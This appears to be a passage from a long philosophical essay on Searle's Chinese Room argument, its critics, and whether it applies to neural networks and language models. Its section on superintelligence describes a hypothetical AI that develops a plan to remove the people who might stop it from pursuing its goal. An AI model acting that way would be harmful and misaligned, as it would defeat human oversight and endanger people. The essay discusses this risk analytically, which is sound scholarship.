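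The thought experiment of gradually replacing a brain's neurons with silicon challenges anyone who is certain that silicon cannot think. Its supporters say that preserving the brain's functional organisation should preserve the mind, and that the alternatives are strange. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, discusses the argument as it applies to consciousness and reports Ned Block's objection that it begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, replacing the neurons would affect it. The person's experience might change without their noticing.

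Other critics doubt that the chips could behave like neurons at all. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who points out that neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signals are hard to separate from their metabolism. If the replacements behave differently, the rest of the brain will too, and we lose the reason for thinking the mind must stay the same.

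These details make the experiment less realistic, but they don't show that its principle is wrong. A supporter can say that the chips need only copy whatever matters for the mind, which might not include protecting a neuron from its own waste. Neither side knows which of the neuron's activities matter, so the objection about unspecified causal powers now applies to both.

### Dennett's and Pinker's criticisms

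In his 1980 commentary "The Milk of Human Intentionality", Daniel Dennett argued that Searle treated intentionality as a wonderful substance that the brain secretes, as the pancreas secretes insulin. Dennett held that the brain's real product is control, since the brain uses information from the senses to guide behaviour appropriately. In his view, an artifact that controlled a body as well as a brain does would not lack any other product of the brain.

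The joke is unfair to the lactation comparison, which concerns how a process depends on its causes and does not require intentionality to be a fluid. Digestion, for example, depends on the chemistry of the stomach but isn't a substance. Dennett's positive claim is more serious. Searle can reply that a brain produces more than control, because he also has thoughts about hamburgers when he reads the restaurant story. But Dennett would say that having those thoughts means being able to respond to the story in the right ways, so the reply only restates the disagreement.

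If understanding makes no difference to behaviour, its evolution is also puzzling, because natural selection favours animals for what they do. Searle can answer that several mechanisms may produce the same behaviour, and that evolution had to use an available one. Birds fly by flapping their wings, although propellers also work. Similarly, animals may have come to behave intelligently by understanding things, even if another sort of machine could do so without understanding. This explains how understanding could have evolved, but the explanation is hard to test without knowing which physical processes produce understanding.

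Steven Pinker objected in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that brain tissue alone is not enough for understanding. Brain tumours, mouse brains and neurons kept alive in a dish have much the same composition as a human brain but don't understand language. He concluded that the brain's special power comes from the pattern of connections among its neurons, which lets them process information in the right way.

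Pinker's examples show that the right material is not enough for a mind. Searle can accept this, because he attributed understanding to a particular biological structure under certain conditions. He can also agree that the pattern of connections is necessary. The examples don't show that the same pattern would be sufficient in another material, because they all change the pattern and keep the material the same. Testing whether it would be requires keeping the pattern and changing the material, which Pylyshyn imagined but nobody has done.

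### Seth and Block on living matter

The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the name "biological naturalism" for a stronger claim than Searle's. Searle originally used it for the view that conscious states are higher-level features of lower-level processes in the brain. Seth claims that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He adds that life need not be based on carbon and that he has not shown that a conscious artifact is impossible.

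Seth also suggests why being alive might matter. Unlike a car factory, which makes only cars, a cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. He thinks that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, that these predictions originally served to keep the body alive, and that emotions are predictions about the state of the body. If conscious experience grew out of the work of staying alive, it may not be possible to reproduce it in a machine that has no life to maintain.

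Seth's view goes well beyond Searle's, which left open which features of the brain matter. If someone built a device from parts that don't maintain themselves, and it still had every effect Searle thought relevant, it would think on Searle's account, but on Seth's it wouldn't be conscious unless it were also alive in some sense. Johannes Kleiner objects in a commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, a non-living machine could have them, and Seth's reasons would support something closer to Searle's more permissive view.

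Seth also draws on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can outlast any particular computer, but keeping its 1s and 0s reliable takes energy. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work this way, and whatever they compute may be inseparable from the tissue that computes it. Searle assumed that the brain runs programs that could also run in water pipes. If Seth's argument is right, the brain may have no such program, and strong AI would be doubtful even if the Chinese Room argument failed.

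Ned Block's claim is closer to Searle's. His paper "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" was circulating by October 2025, and his website lists it in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* for 2026. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a post on the SelfAwarePatterns blog, Block distinguishes the computational roles that brain processes play from the "subcomputational" mechanisms that fill those roles. He argues that many theories of consciousness consider only the roles and neglect the possibility that consciousness needs the mechanisms. Someone could object that the mechanisms also compute, but Block answers that they eventually depend on something that isn't computation.

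Block's position allows for other materials, although his title suggests that the material is what matters. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing him on the podcast Mindscape, says that Block would count a creature as conscious if different chemical reactions carried out the same sort of physiological processes. Searle's Martians would pass this test. Block goes further than Searle by saying that the important difference might lie in the processes beneath the level of computation. Searle could accept this as a hypothesis about what the causal powers are, but the Chinese Room gives no reason to prefer it to others.

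Seth and Block both write about consciousness, while the Chinese Room is about understanding. On the podcast, Block separates phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, decisions and reports. He considers it a real possibility that machines could have access without experience. Whether such a machine would understand Chinese depends on whether understanding has to be experienced. Searle thought it must at least be possible to experience understanding, but someone who disagrees could accept Block's view and still think a machine without experiences understands.

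## What the argument says about machine behaviour

Searle supposes that the man in the room gives Chinese answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's, and argues that the man still understands no Chinese. Because Searle assumes this level of performance, his argument can't show that a machine will perform badly, although people sometimes use it that way.

### Perfect answers and simulated rain

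Near the end of the 1980 article, Searle compares the room with the adding machine on his desk, which can calculate but has no thoughts about numbers. In his view, a system could match a native Chinese speaker's "input and output capabilities" without understanding any Chinese, whatever program it runs.

Searle needs the man in the room to answer without mistakes. Otherwise, a defender of strong AI could say that the man had a poor program, and that with a better one he would both answer correctly and understand. Searle blocks this reply by letting his opponents have the best program they can imagine.

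Searle also had a general reason for thinking that programs could do so well. His 1980 article mentions that a computer can simulate "the formal features of any process whatever", though he is describing other people's view of the mind there. In his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, he made much the same claim himself. He relied on Church's thesis, the widely accepted principle that a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out as a series of precise steps. If people could describe the brain's operations in that way, a computer could simulate them, just as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. This shows only what is possible in principle, not whether anyone will write the program or how long it would take to run.

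Searle thought people confuse simulating a thing with producing it. A computer simulation of a five-alarm fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so he asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He said the same about pain and love, which he thought were neither harder nor easier to simulate than thinking.

Searle's rainstorm comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because simulating some things does produce them. A computer that simulates a person doing long division gets the real quotient, and a simulated translation is a translation that people can read. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like division, so the rainstorm only illustrates his view, and he has to rely on the man in the room to support it.

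Most of what people want from computers is correct answers, as when they use one to do division. A correct translation, proof or diagnosis is just as useful if nothing understood the question, and a simulated rainstorm can give an accurate forecast without getting anything wet. Searle can therefore consistently say that a computer understands nothing and still expect it to succeed at any task that only requires the right outputs.

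Searle's thought experiment assumes that something without understanding can keep giving the right answers. The argument therefore does not show that a machine without understanding must eventually make mistakes, though that might be true of the machines people actually build.

### Deep Blue and Watson

Searle made the same argument about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he retold his thought experiment with chess in place of Chinese. A man who has never heard of chess receives symbols, looks up what to do with them and hands back other symbols, which people outside the room recognise as winning moves. Searle thought the real contest had been between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers.

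In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Searle responded with a *Wall Street Journal* article called "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". He said Watson hadn't understood the questions or its own answers, and didn't know it was playing a game.

Searle didn't dispute either victory, and he didn't predict that the next machine would fail at some harder task. His remark about the engineers is the weakest part of his response to Deep Blue. They deserve credit for building the machine, but none of them could have beaten Kasparov, so the ability to play at that level belonged to the machine. Searle could have conceded this without weakening his argument, because a machine might play superb chess without knowing that it is playing.

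The chess version also gives Searle's critics no new reason to agree with him, because someone who thinks the whole system might understand Chinese will think it might understand chess too.

### What behaviour can show

Turing proposed his test partly because nobody can check from the inside whether another person thinks. In 1950 he wrote that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. The man in Searle's room is a problem for this proposal because, as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) puts it, he has in effect passed an unrestricted Turing test. If neither he nor anything else in the room understands Chinese, passing the test doesn't guarantee understanding.

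Searle called the Turing test "unashamedly behavioristic". Behaviourists hold that having a mind is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. But someone can reject behaviourism and still treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles without thinking that measles is a rash.

Searle treated behaviour as evidence when he answered what he called the combination reply. Its supporters imagine a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a brain-shaped computer in its skull that simulates every synapse of a human brain. They say we would surely have to accept that this robot, taken as a whole, has thoughts about things. Searle agreed that accepting this would be "rational and indeed irresistible", as long as we knew nothing more about the robot. He added that the brain-shaped computer and the synapses hardly matter, since the robot's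 appearance and behaviour would be enough to persuade us.

But Searle then supposes that we open the robot and find a man inside. The man receives symbols from the robot's sensors, follows rules and sends back symbols that move its limbs, without knowing that he is controlling a robot. Searle thinks we would then regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", because we could explain everything it does without supposing that it has a mind.

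Searle contrasts the robot with apes and dogs. We believe that these animals have minds because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because their eyes, noses and skin are made of much the same stuff as ours. Only the first reason applies to the robot, and it no longer applies once we learn how the robot works.

If any explanation of behaviour that leaves out the mind counted against having one, Searle's reply to the combination reply would also count against human minds. Neuroscientists may one day explain everything a person does in terms of neurons, without mentioning beliefs, and we wouldn't conclude that people have no beliefs. Searle would answer that neurons produce beliefs, so the two explanations don't compete, whereas following a program doesn't produce any. That answer relies on his conclusion about programs, so his reply is only as strong as the original thought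 experiment.

According to the other minds reply, which Searle heard at Yale, behaviour is all we have to go on with other people. If we accept that they understand Chinese because of what they say and do, we should accept the same of a computer that says and does the same things. Searle answered that his question was what he attributes to people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that what he attributes can't be just a program and its outputs, because those can exist without the mental state.

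The same 2020 paper similarly distinguishes finding out whether a person is in a certain mental state from working out how to create that state in a machine. It also compares the man's responses to the same joke in English and in Chinese. He can give a suitably amused reply in either language, but the joke can make him laugh only in English.

Searle's answer works against anyone who thinks that understanding *is* behaviour. It helps less when we don't know how a machine works. Searle himself says it would then be rational to accept that the machine has a mind if it behaves enough like a person over a wide enough range. A critic can add that if similar behaviour and similar material are both evidence, a machine that resembles us only in behaviour still gives us some evidence of a mind, though weaker evidence than a dog, which resembles us in both.

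### Treating the argument as a limit on AI

Some people cite the Chinese Room as a reason to think that AI will not reach human abilities. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence cannot emerge from present kinds of neural network, however large they become, and draws on the Chinese Room among other arguments. In an appendix, he writes of the Chinese Room that "we are complaining that the machine is not capable enough", and he agrees with the complaint.

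Searle had no such complaint. The man in the room already answers as well as a native speaker, so making him better at conversation would change nothing. Bui is closer to Searle when he says that turning inputs into the right outputs isn't enough for intelligence, if "intelligence" means having a mind. But in that sense, the point doesn't support his forecast about which tasks neural networks will fail to do. The forecast has to rest on his other reasons, such as his claim that present networks can't restructure themselves as they run.

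Searle's Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus did argue that programs would fall short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1965 report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" argued that formal rules for manipulating symbols could not capture key features of human mental life. He expanded the case in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought that people rely on intuition and on background know-how that nobody has put into words, and that AI researchers were wrong to assume they could turn understanding into explicit rules.

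If Dreyfus was right, programs made of explicit rules should do badly wherever people depend on that background. Programmers can test this prediction by writing better programs. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to MacHack, a program from MIT. AI researchers gave the loss a lot of attention, although he maintained that he had only described how poorly programs played when he wrote his report. The game was relevant to Dreyfus's criticism, which was partly about what programs can do, but not to Searle's argument, because Searle would have accepted that a program could make those moves.

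Searle's and Dreyfus's criticisms are independent. Someone can accept Searle's argument and still expect computers to outperform people at everything. Someone who accepts Dreyfus's can think that no set of rules will ever produce good conversation, but that if one did, the machine running it would understand.

Changes in the meaning of "strong AI" have made it easier to confuse claims about machines' minds with claims about their abilities. Searle used the phrase for a claim about minds. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig kept part of this meaning in earlier editions of their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They called the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent the weak AI hypothesis, and the claim that such machines would really be thinking the strong AI hypothesis. Unlike Searle's weak AI, their weak AI hypothesis is about ability.

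In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil dropped the reference to minds and used "strong AI" for machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. In their fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig reported that the definition had shifted towards "human-level" or "general" AI, meaning programs that can do a very wide variety of tasks as well as a person can. Bui's reference list also uses the newer meaning, in a note on a 1987 paper by John McCarthy that defines "weak" as limited to one domain and "strong" as general.

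"Strong AI" can mean AI as able as a person, but Searle used the term in a different sense when he argued against it. It therefore doesn't follow that he argued against the possibility of AI as able as a person, though readers who know only the first sense will naturally conclude that he did.

### Treating good performance as a refutation

A machine does not refute Searle by doing something well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Paul Thagard thinks self-driving cars have refuted the Chinese Room argument. But a car that drives itself safely shows that a machine can drive, which Searle had no reason to deny. In his 2014 essay on superintelligence, Searle said that for many purposes, including driving cars, it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious.

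Self-driving cars could support a better argument. A car's internal states respond to actual roads and pedestrians, and perhaps this gives them a meaning that the symbols in the room lack for the man. Searle would answer as he did about the robot, that a man inside could handle the symbols from the cameras without learning that they came from a road. This dispute is about whether a connection to the world supplies meaning, and a car that drove badly would have the same sort of connection.

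*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a similar mistake about neural networks. It mentions their success at recognising images and handling language, then takes their existence and properties as empirical evidence that Searle's argument is invalid. It correctly observes that Searle meant his argument not to depend on the state of technology. But if Searle grants every level of performance in advance, better performance alone can't refute his argument. Someone might instead argue that neural networks are not programs in Searle's sense, but they would then have to discuss how the networks work.

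*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), by contrast, says that translation systems based on deep learning seem to realise the Chinese Room scenario, at least in part. On this view, we still have to ask whether anything in the scenario understands, even when the software translates well.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. People chose OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a particular character. They chose ELIZA, the 1960s program that Searle mentioned in his original article, 23% of the time.

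GPT-4.5's result goes well beyond Turing's 1950 forecast that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. It still falls far short of what Searle stipulated, which was that a native Chinese speaker could question the man in the room for as long as she liked and never be able to tell him from another native speaker. If GPT-4.5 had met that standard, it would have matched the behaviour Searle described, and he would still have asked whether it understood.

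The second result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. Those scores don't support Searle's argument, which doesn't imply that machines will fail at these games or at anything else. High scores wouldn't count against it either, because we can't tell from a score whether running a program is enough for understanding.

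If intelligent behaviour is good evidence of a mind even when we know that a program produces it, we have more evidence now than we had in 1980. That is a reason to believe that some machines understand, but only for someone who has already answered Searle's argument on other grounds.

### Whether the rule book could be a trick

A deeper objection is that Searle should not have assumed perfect performance without saying what the rule book is like. The computer scientist Hector Levesque makes this objection in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) to defend the systems reply. Searle had answered that reply by having the man memorise the book. Levesque says that whether the man would learn Chinese this way depends on the book. A Type 1 book would let him produce the right answers without knowing Chinese, while a Type 2 book would teach him the language. Levesque claims that there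 are no Type 1 books for Chinese.

Nobody knows what a complete rule book for Chinese would contain, so Levesque argues from a simpler case. In his Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. Book A contains every possible answer. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. Someone who uses Book A is only looking up answers. But the book would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10<sup>100</sup>, so no such book could exist.

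Book B is more like a pamphlet, with a table of the sums of single digits and some rules for using it. To add 7 to 85, for example, the person looks up 7 and 5, finds 12, and keeps the 2. Then he looks up 1 and 8 and finds 09, which gives 092. Other rules tell him to work through each column of the list this way and carry what is left over into the next. According to Levesque, someone who memorises Book B has really learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and the book disguises the digits as unfamiliar symbols.

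Levesque also considers stranger methods, such as a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The person would still have to use it repeatedly to add twenty numbers, which Levesque counts as addition in base ten billion. He argues that when a complete table is too big to exist, the only way to get the right totals is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, and that this is what adding is. An unrestricted conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than a sum, so he thinks it even less likely that anyone could fake one.

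Choi puts a similar argument inside the Chinese Room itself. People outside can ask the man, in Chinese, to add or multiply any numbers they like. There are infinitely many such questions and the book has a finite number of pages, so it can't list all the answers and must contain a method for working them out. Real questioners would only ask a limited number of questions, but Choi shows that a list of replies would still be far too long. A table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries. He concludes that the intelligence is in the rule book, because its writers had to put general knowledge into it and it then answers questions they never considered.

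Levesque and Choi are right that a book which always gives correct answers must contain a method for working them out. This is a good reply to anyone who pictures the room as a huge phrase book or infers from the story that computers only repeat what people have told them. But Searle said that his book contained rules and that his opponents could choose any program, so they could choose one with rules for arithmetic like those in Book B.

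Levesque's example is also compatible with Searle's conclusion. Levesque says that the person who memorises Book B need not know that the symbols stand for numbers. If the same were true of a book for Chinese, the man could memorise it and converse fluently without knowing that a certain symbol stands for hamburgers, as Searle describes. Levesque could say that the man would know Chinese without realising it. It sounds natural to say this of adding, which is a skill, but less natural to say it of understanding a story, which seems to include knowing what the story is about.

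Choi says that wherever people can specify the correct answers, the right arrangement of symbols is enough to produce them, and that this answers Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. But Searle already grants in his story that rules about symbols can produce correct answers. Choi's conclusion about meaning depends on treating the meaning in a domain as whatever selection and ordering of operations gives correct outputs there, and a reader who accepted that account would already disagree with Searle.

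Levesque mentions an earlier, more drastic objection by Robert French, who argued in 2000 that no book of any kind could do what Searle asks, and that the thought experiment is therefore empty. But if French is right, his objection doesn't help defenders of strong AI, because no computer could run the program that is supposed to make it understand Chinese.

### Superintelligence and the absence of desires

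In October 2014 The New York Review of Books published "What Your Computer Can't Know", in which Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom along with a book by Luciano Floridi. Bostrom had warned that machines much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Searle replied that this was "not a real danger", and his reasons went roughly as follows:

1. Computers are not conscious.
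2. Without consciousness, a machine has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. Without real motives, it can't set out on its own to destroy us.

The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) found Searle's case against both books persuasive. But the first step of that case, that the machine isn't conscious, doesn't follow from the Chinese Room. Searle admitted this in 1990, when he allowed that a computer might give off consciousness as it gives off heat. His review of the books also repeated his later argument that computation exists only relative to an observer, which COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises, but that argument doesn't show that the machine's circuits produce no consciousness.

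The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* that Searle's reassurance fails even if he is right about the first two steps. Searle accepts that a computer could in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A person can come to want to wipe out humanity and act on that desire. A computer that reproduced her behaviour would act the same way and do the same harm, driven by whatever inside it corresponds to her desire. Häggström calls this a "z-desire", where the z stands for "zombie", a philosopher's term for something that behaves like a conscious being without being conscious.

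Searle could reply that he denied only that machines would turn on us "all by themselves". He said it was easy to imagine a conscious programmer building robots to kill every human being in sight, and in that case the danger comes from the programmer. The disagreement is then about whether a machine could develop harmful behaviour that nobody had planned.

Häggström's example of unplanned behaviour is a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to rate a position highly when both its rooks are on a particular file, and so tend to move them there, although no programmer told it to. He sees no reason why a far more capable system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible could not develop, in the same way, a plan to remove the people who might stop it. The chess example shows that a program can develop new means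 to its goal without having real desires. Neither the example nor the Chinese Room argument shows how likely a dangerous plan is.

*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that Searle was answering a story about machines that come to resent people. Malice may well require consciousness, so Searle's argument can give some comfort to readers who fear that a computer could hate them. But Bostrom's scenario needs only a system that is very good at planning and prediction. Russell, the textbook author, wrote that the main worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He explained that when a system pursues a goal that depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extremes, and people may care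 about one of those.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also makes no assumption about whether such a machine would have experiences or "true intentionality". He thought, against Searle, that it could have true intentionality.

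## Whether the conclusion covers neural networks and language models

Schank's group wrote their program by hand, including its information about restaurants. To make a language model, engineers instead set up a network of artificial neurons, and a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in it until it predicts text well. If Searle's argument applied only to rules that people had written out, it would have little bearing on such systems.

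### What counts as a program

Searle wrote in 1980 that his conclusion did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and applied to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. Given enough tape and time, it can do any calculation that an ordinary computer can. So the argument covers anything a digital computer does by running a program, however the program was produced.

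A trained network running on a digital computer fits this description. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fairly short list of instructions for multiplying and adding make up a program in Searle's sense, because a person or a machine can follow the instructions by looking only at the shapes of the digits. Training is also a program, which compares the network's prediction with the real text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

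The argument doesn't require the man in the room to know the reasons for the rules he follows, so it can still apply to a neural network even though nobody can look at the weights and say what rule for conversation they express.

### The brain simulator reply

People at Berkeley and MIT presented Searle with a harder case, in which a machine runs a program that simulates every neuron firing in a native Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story and answers questions about it. If we deny that the machine understands the story, they asked, wouldn't we also have to deny that she does?

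Searle found the brain simulator reply an odd one from a defender of strong AI, since the attraction of strong AI was that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. Even if it is odd, that doesn't answer the reply, because a brain simulation is a program, and strong AI requires only that some program be enough for a mind.

Searle's main answer was to have the man operate water pipes instead of rearranging symbols. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse (a junction between neurons) in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English program which valves to open and close, and the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks that the two together understand it, he replied that the man could in principle do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.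 Searle took this to show that the pattern of firings is not enough for understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the evidence in the water-pipe version differs from that in the original room. In the original, the man could tell us that he didn't understand the story. With the pipes he only turns valves, and we rely on a feeling that waterworks don't understand things. Gottfried Leibniz relied on a similar feeling some three centuries ago, when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only neurons releasing chemicals onto one another, and brains do understand. So failing to see understanding among the pipes is weak evidence that there isn't any.

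If the man does everything in his imagination, the argument can again rely on his own report that he understands nothing. But it also faces the same objection as Searle's answer to the systems reply, that something in the man might understand even though he doesn't.

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains can't understand, because they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle can answer that we already know brains understand, so they must have whatever understanding requires, while the water pipes in his example share only the brain's pattern of firings. That is a fair answer to Kurzweil, but it doesn't show that the pattern isn't enough for understanding.

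### The Chinese gym

By 1990 many researchers were working on neural networks instead of programs like Schank's. Churchland and Churchland described a simple one with three layers of units. Each unit passes signals to the units in the next layer, and each connection has a weight that makes the signal stronger or weaker. The weights determine the network's output for each input. Researchers can train such a network on examples even when they can't state the rule that the examples follow.

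The Churchlands thought that a network of this kind escapes Searle's argument even if the argument is sound. They thought his argument was about machines that manipulate symbols according to rules, and that a network doesn't basically work that way, though it might learn to manipulate symbols as one of its skills.

Searle replied in the same issue that a serial machine, which does one step at a time, can compute anything that a parallel machine can. Researchers at the time usually ran their networks on serial computers. He then imagined a Chinese gym, a hall of men who speak only English and do the work of the network's units and connections. With the right adjustments, the gym would give correct answers in Chinese, but nobody in it would understand any Chinese.

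Others had already imagined crowds acting as computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the whole population of China phoning one another in the pattern in which neurons fire.

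Churchland and Churchland had two objections to the gym. No neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the person does, so it doesn't matter that nobody in the gym understands Chinese. The gym would also have to be far bigger than Searle suggested. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with over 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, so a fair simulation would take at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands thought that if such a crowd faithfully copied the brain's connections, the default assumption should be that it would think, though there was no guarantee.

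The Churchlands are right that the men in Searle's gym could each fail to understand Chinese even if the gym as a whole understood it. Searle's better argument is that a serial machine can do any computation a parallel one can, so one man could do all of the gym's calculations himself, one after another. If doing them wouldn't be enough for him to understand Chinese, it wouldn't be enough for the gym either. Like the original argument, this assumes that nothing else in the room understands Chinese. Searle also granted that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, but he denied that computation would be the reason.

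The Churchlands claim that neural networks don't follow rules for symbols. This is true in the sense that a trained network need not contain any rule about burned hamburgers and angry customers. But a digital computer that runs the network follows exact rules for numerals, which are symbols, and that is all Searle's argument requires.

Searle's argument may not apply to neural networks built directly into hardware. The Churchlands describe an artificial retina that Carver Mead's group at Caltech made from analogue circuits, which respond to real light with continuously varying signals. It's doubtful that such a chip runs a program. If a whole brain of such chips understood something, the physics of the circuits might be the reason, and Searle had no objection to that. Today's language models run on digital chips, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

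### A language model worked out by hand

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It works roughly like this:

1. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
2. It looks up each token in a table and copies out the row of numbers it finds there, often several thousand of them.
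3. It takes these rows through a few dozen layers. In each layer, it combines each token's row with the rows of the tokens before it, and then changes every row separately. Both steps consist mostly of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results.
4. From the last row it calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.
5. It chooses one of the likelier tokens, often by a random draw, adds it to the end of the text and starts again.

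A person could do all of this with pencil and paper. Suppose a row contains the numbers 0.5 and 2, and the weights for them are 3 and −1. The person multiplies to get 1.5 and −2, then adds these and writes down −0.5. Another rule might tell them to replace any negative result with 0. They would need printed tables for a few harder functions and dice for the random draw, but they wouldn't need to know that the numbers have anything to do with language. They would have even less contact with Chinese than the man in Searle's room, who at least handled the characters.

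To run a language model by hand, the man in the room would have to do about two operations per weight for each new word, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, that is about 14 billion operations per word. At ten seconds each, with no breaks, one word would take him about 4,400 years, and a hundred-word answer would take 440,000 years. With a thousand weights to a page, his rule book would run to seven million pages.

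Tens of millions of people working at the same time could probably produce a word within a day or so, because most of the sums within a layer don't depend on one another. They would be a real Chinese gym and would arrive at the same word as the man working alone.

The size of the calculation doesn't affect the logic of Searle's argument, which needs only a case that is possible in principle, but it does make the case harder to judge. To answer the systems reply, Searle had the man memorise the whole rule book, and nobody knows what it would be like to hold seven billion numbers in mind and use all of them for every word. Searle's defenders can say that it would just be more multiplication, and that nobody learns what a code means by doing arithmetic on it. This is plausible, but they would be guessing about a mind very unlike ours.

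### Dennett on speed

Some critics think the man's slowness matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to react is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. A computer that produces fifty words a second is about seven trillion times faster than the man with his pencil. On Dennett's view, the computer might be intelligent even if the man's calculation is not.

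Tim Maudlin replied in 1989 that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. According to the encyclopedia, Searle's claim is about understanding, not quick thinking. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we don't understand our own languages.

Maudlin seems to be right about understanding, since someone who takes a year to answer a letter may have understood it perfectly well. Dennett's point applies better to practical intelligence, because an animal that needed 4,400 years to decide on each step would not survive.

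The speed objection supports part of Searle's conclusion. The same program can run quickly or slowly, so if understanding requires speed, running the program is not enough. A defender of strong AI might not mind this much, since she could still claim that anything running the right program fast enough understands, whatever its hardware. The man in the room would then not be a counterexample, because he is too slow. Searle would have to rely on Maudlin's question of why speed should produce understanding where there was none.

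### What follows for language models

If Searle's argument is sound, no language model understands anything solely because it runs its program. This holds for models of every size, because Searle let his opponents choose any program they liked. More weights, more training text or more chips working in parallel would produce a better program or run it faster, but neither would be enough by itself for understanding.

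It doesn't follow that language models understand nothing. As with the laptop, that conclusion would require a further premise about the machines they run on and anything else that might give them understanding.

The argument also leaves open whether a language model could be *part* of something that understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical patient, Otto, who loses a neuron to disease. Surgeons replace it with an artificial one, which Searle controls by radio from the Chinese Room. A light comes on when the neighbouring neurons are active. Searle then looks up what to do and moves some switches, and the artificial neuron releases the same chemicals the real one would have. Neither Searle nor Otto knows about the arrangement.

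The encyclopedia uses this case to raise the disputed question of what happens as Searle takes over more and more of Otto's neurons, but the first replacement is enough here. With one neuron replaced, it would be very strange to say that Otto no longer understands English. Yet Searle, who runs the program for that neuron, has no idea what Otto is thinking. So something can run a program without understanding and still be a working part of a person who does understand. A language model might play a similar part in some larger system, though this is no reason to think that any existing system is like Otto.

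### Cameras, tools and human text

The larger system that people most often propose is a robot. In the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, the computer sits inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The robot walks about, hammers nails and eats, as well as exchanging symbols for symbols. Supporters of the reply thought that this robot, unlike Schank's computer, would really understand.

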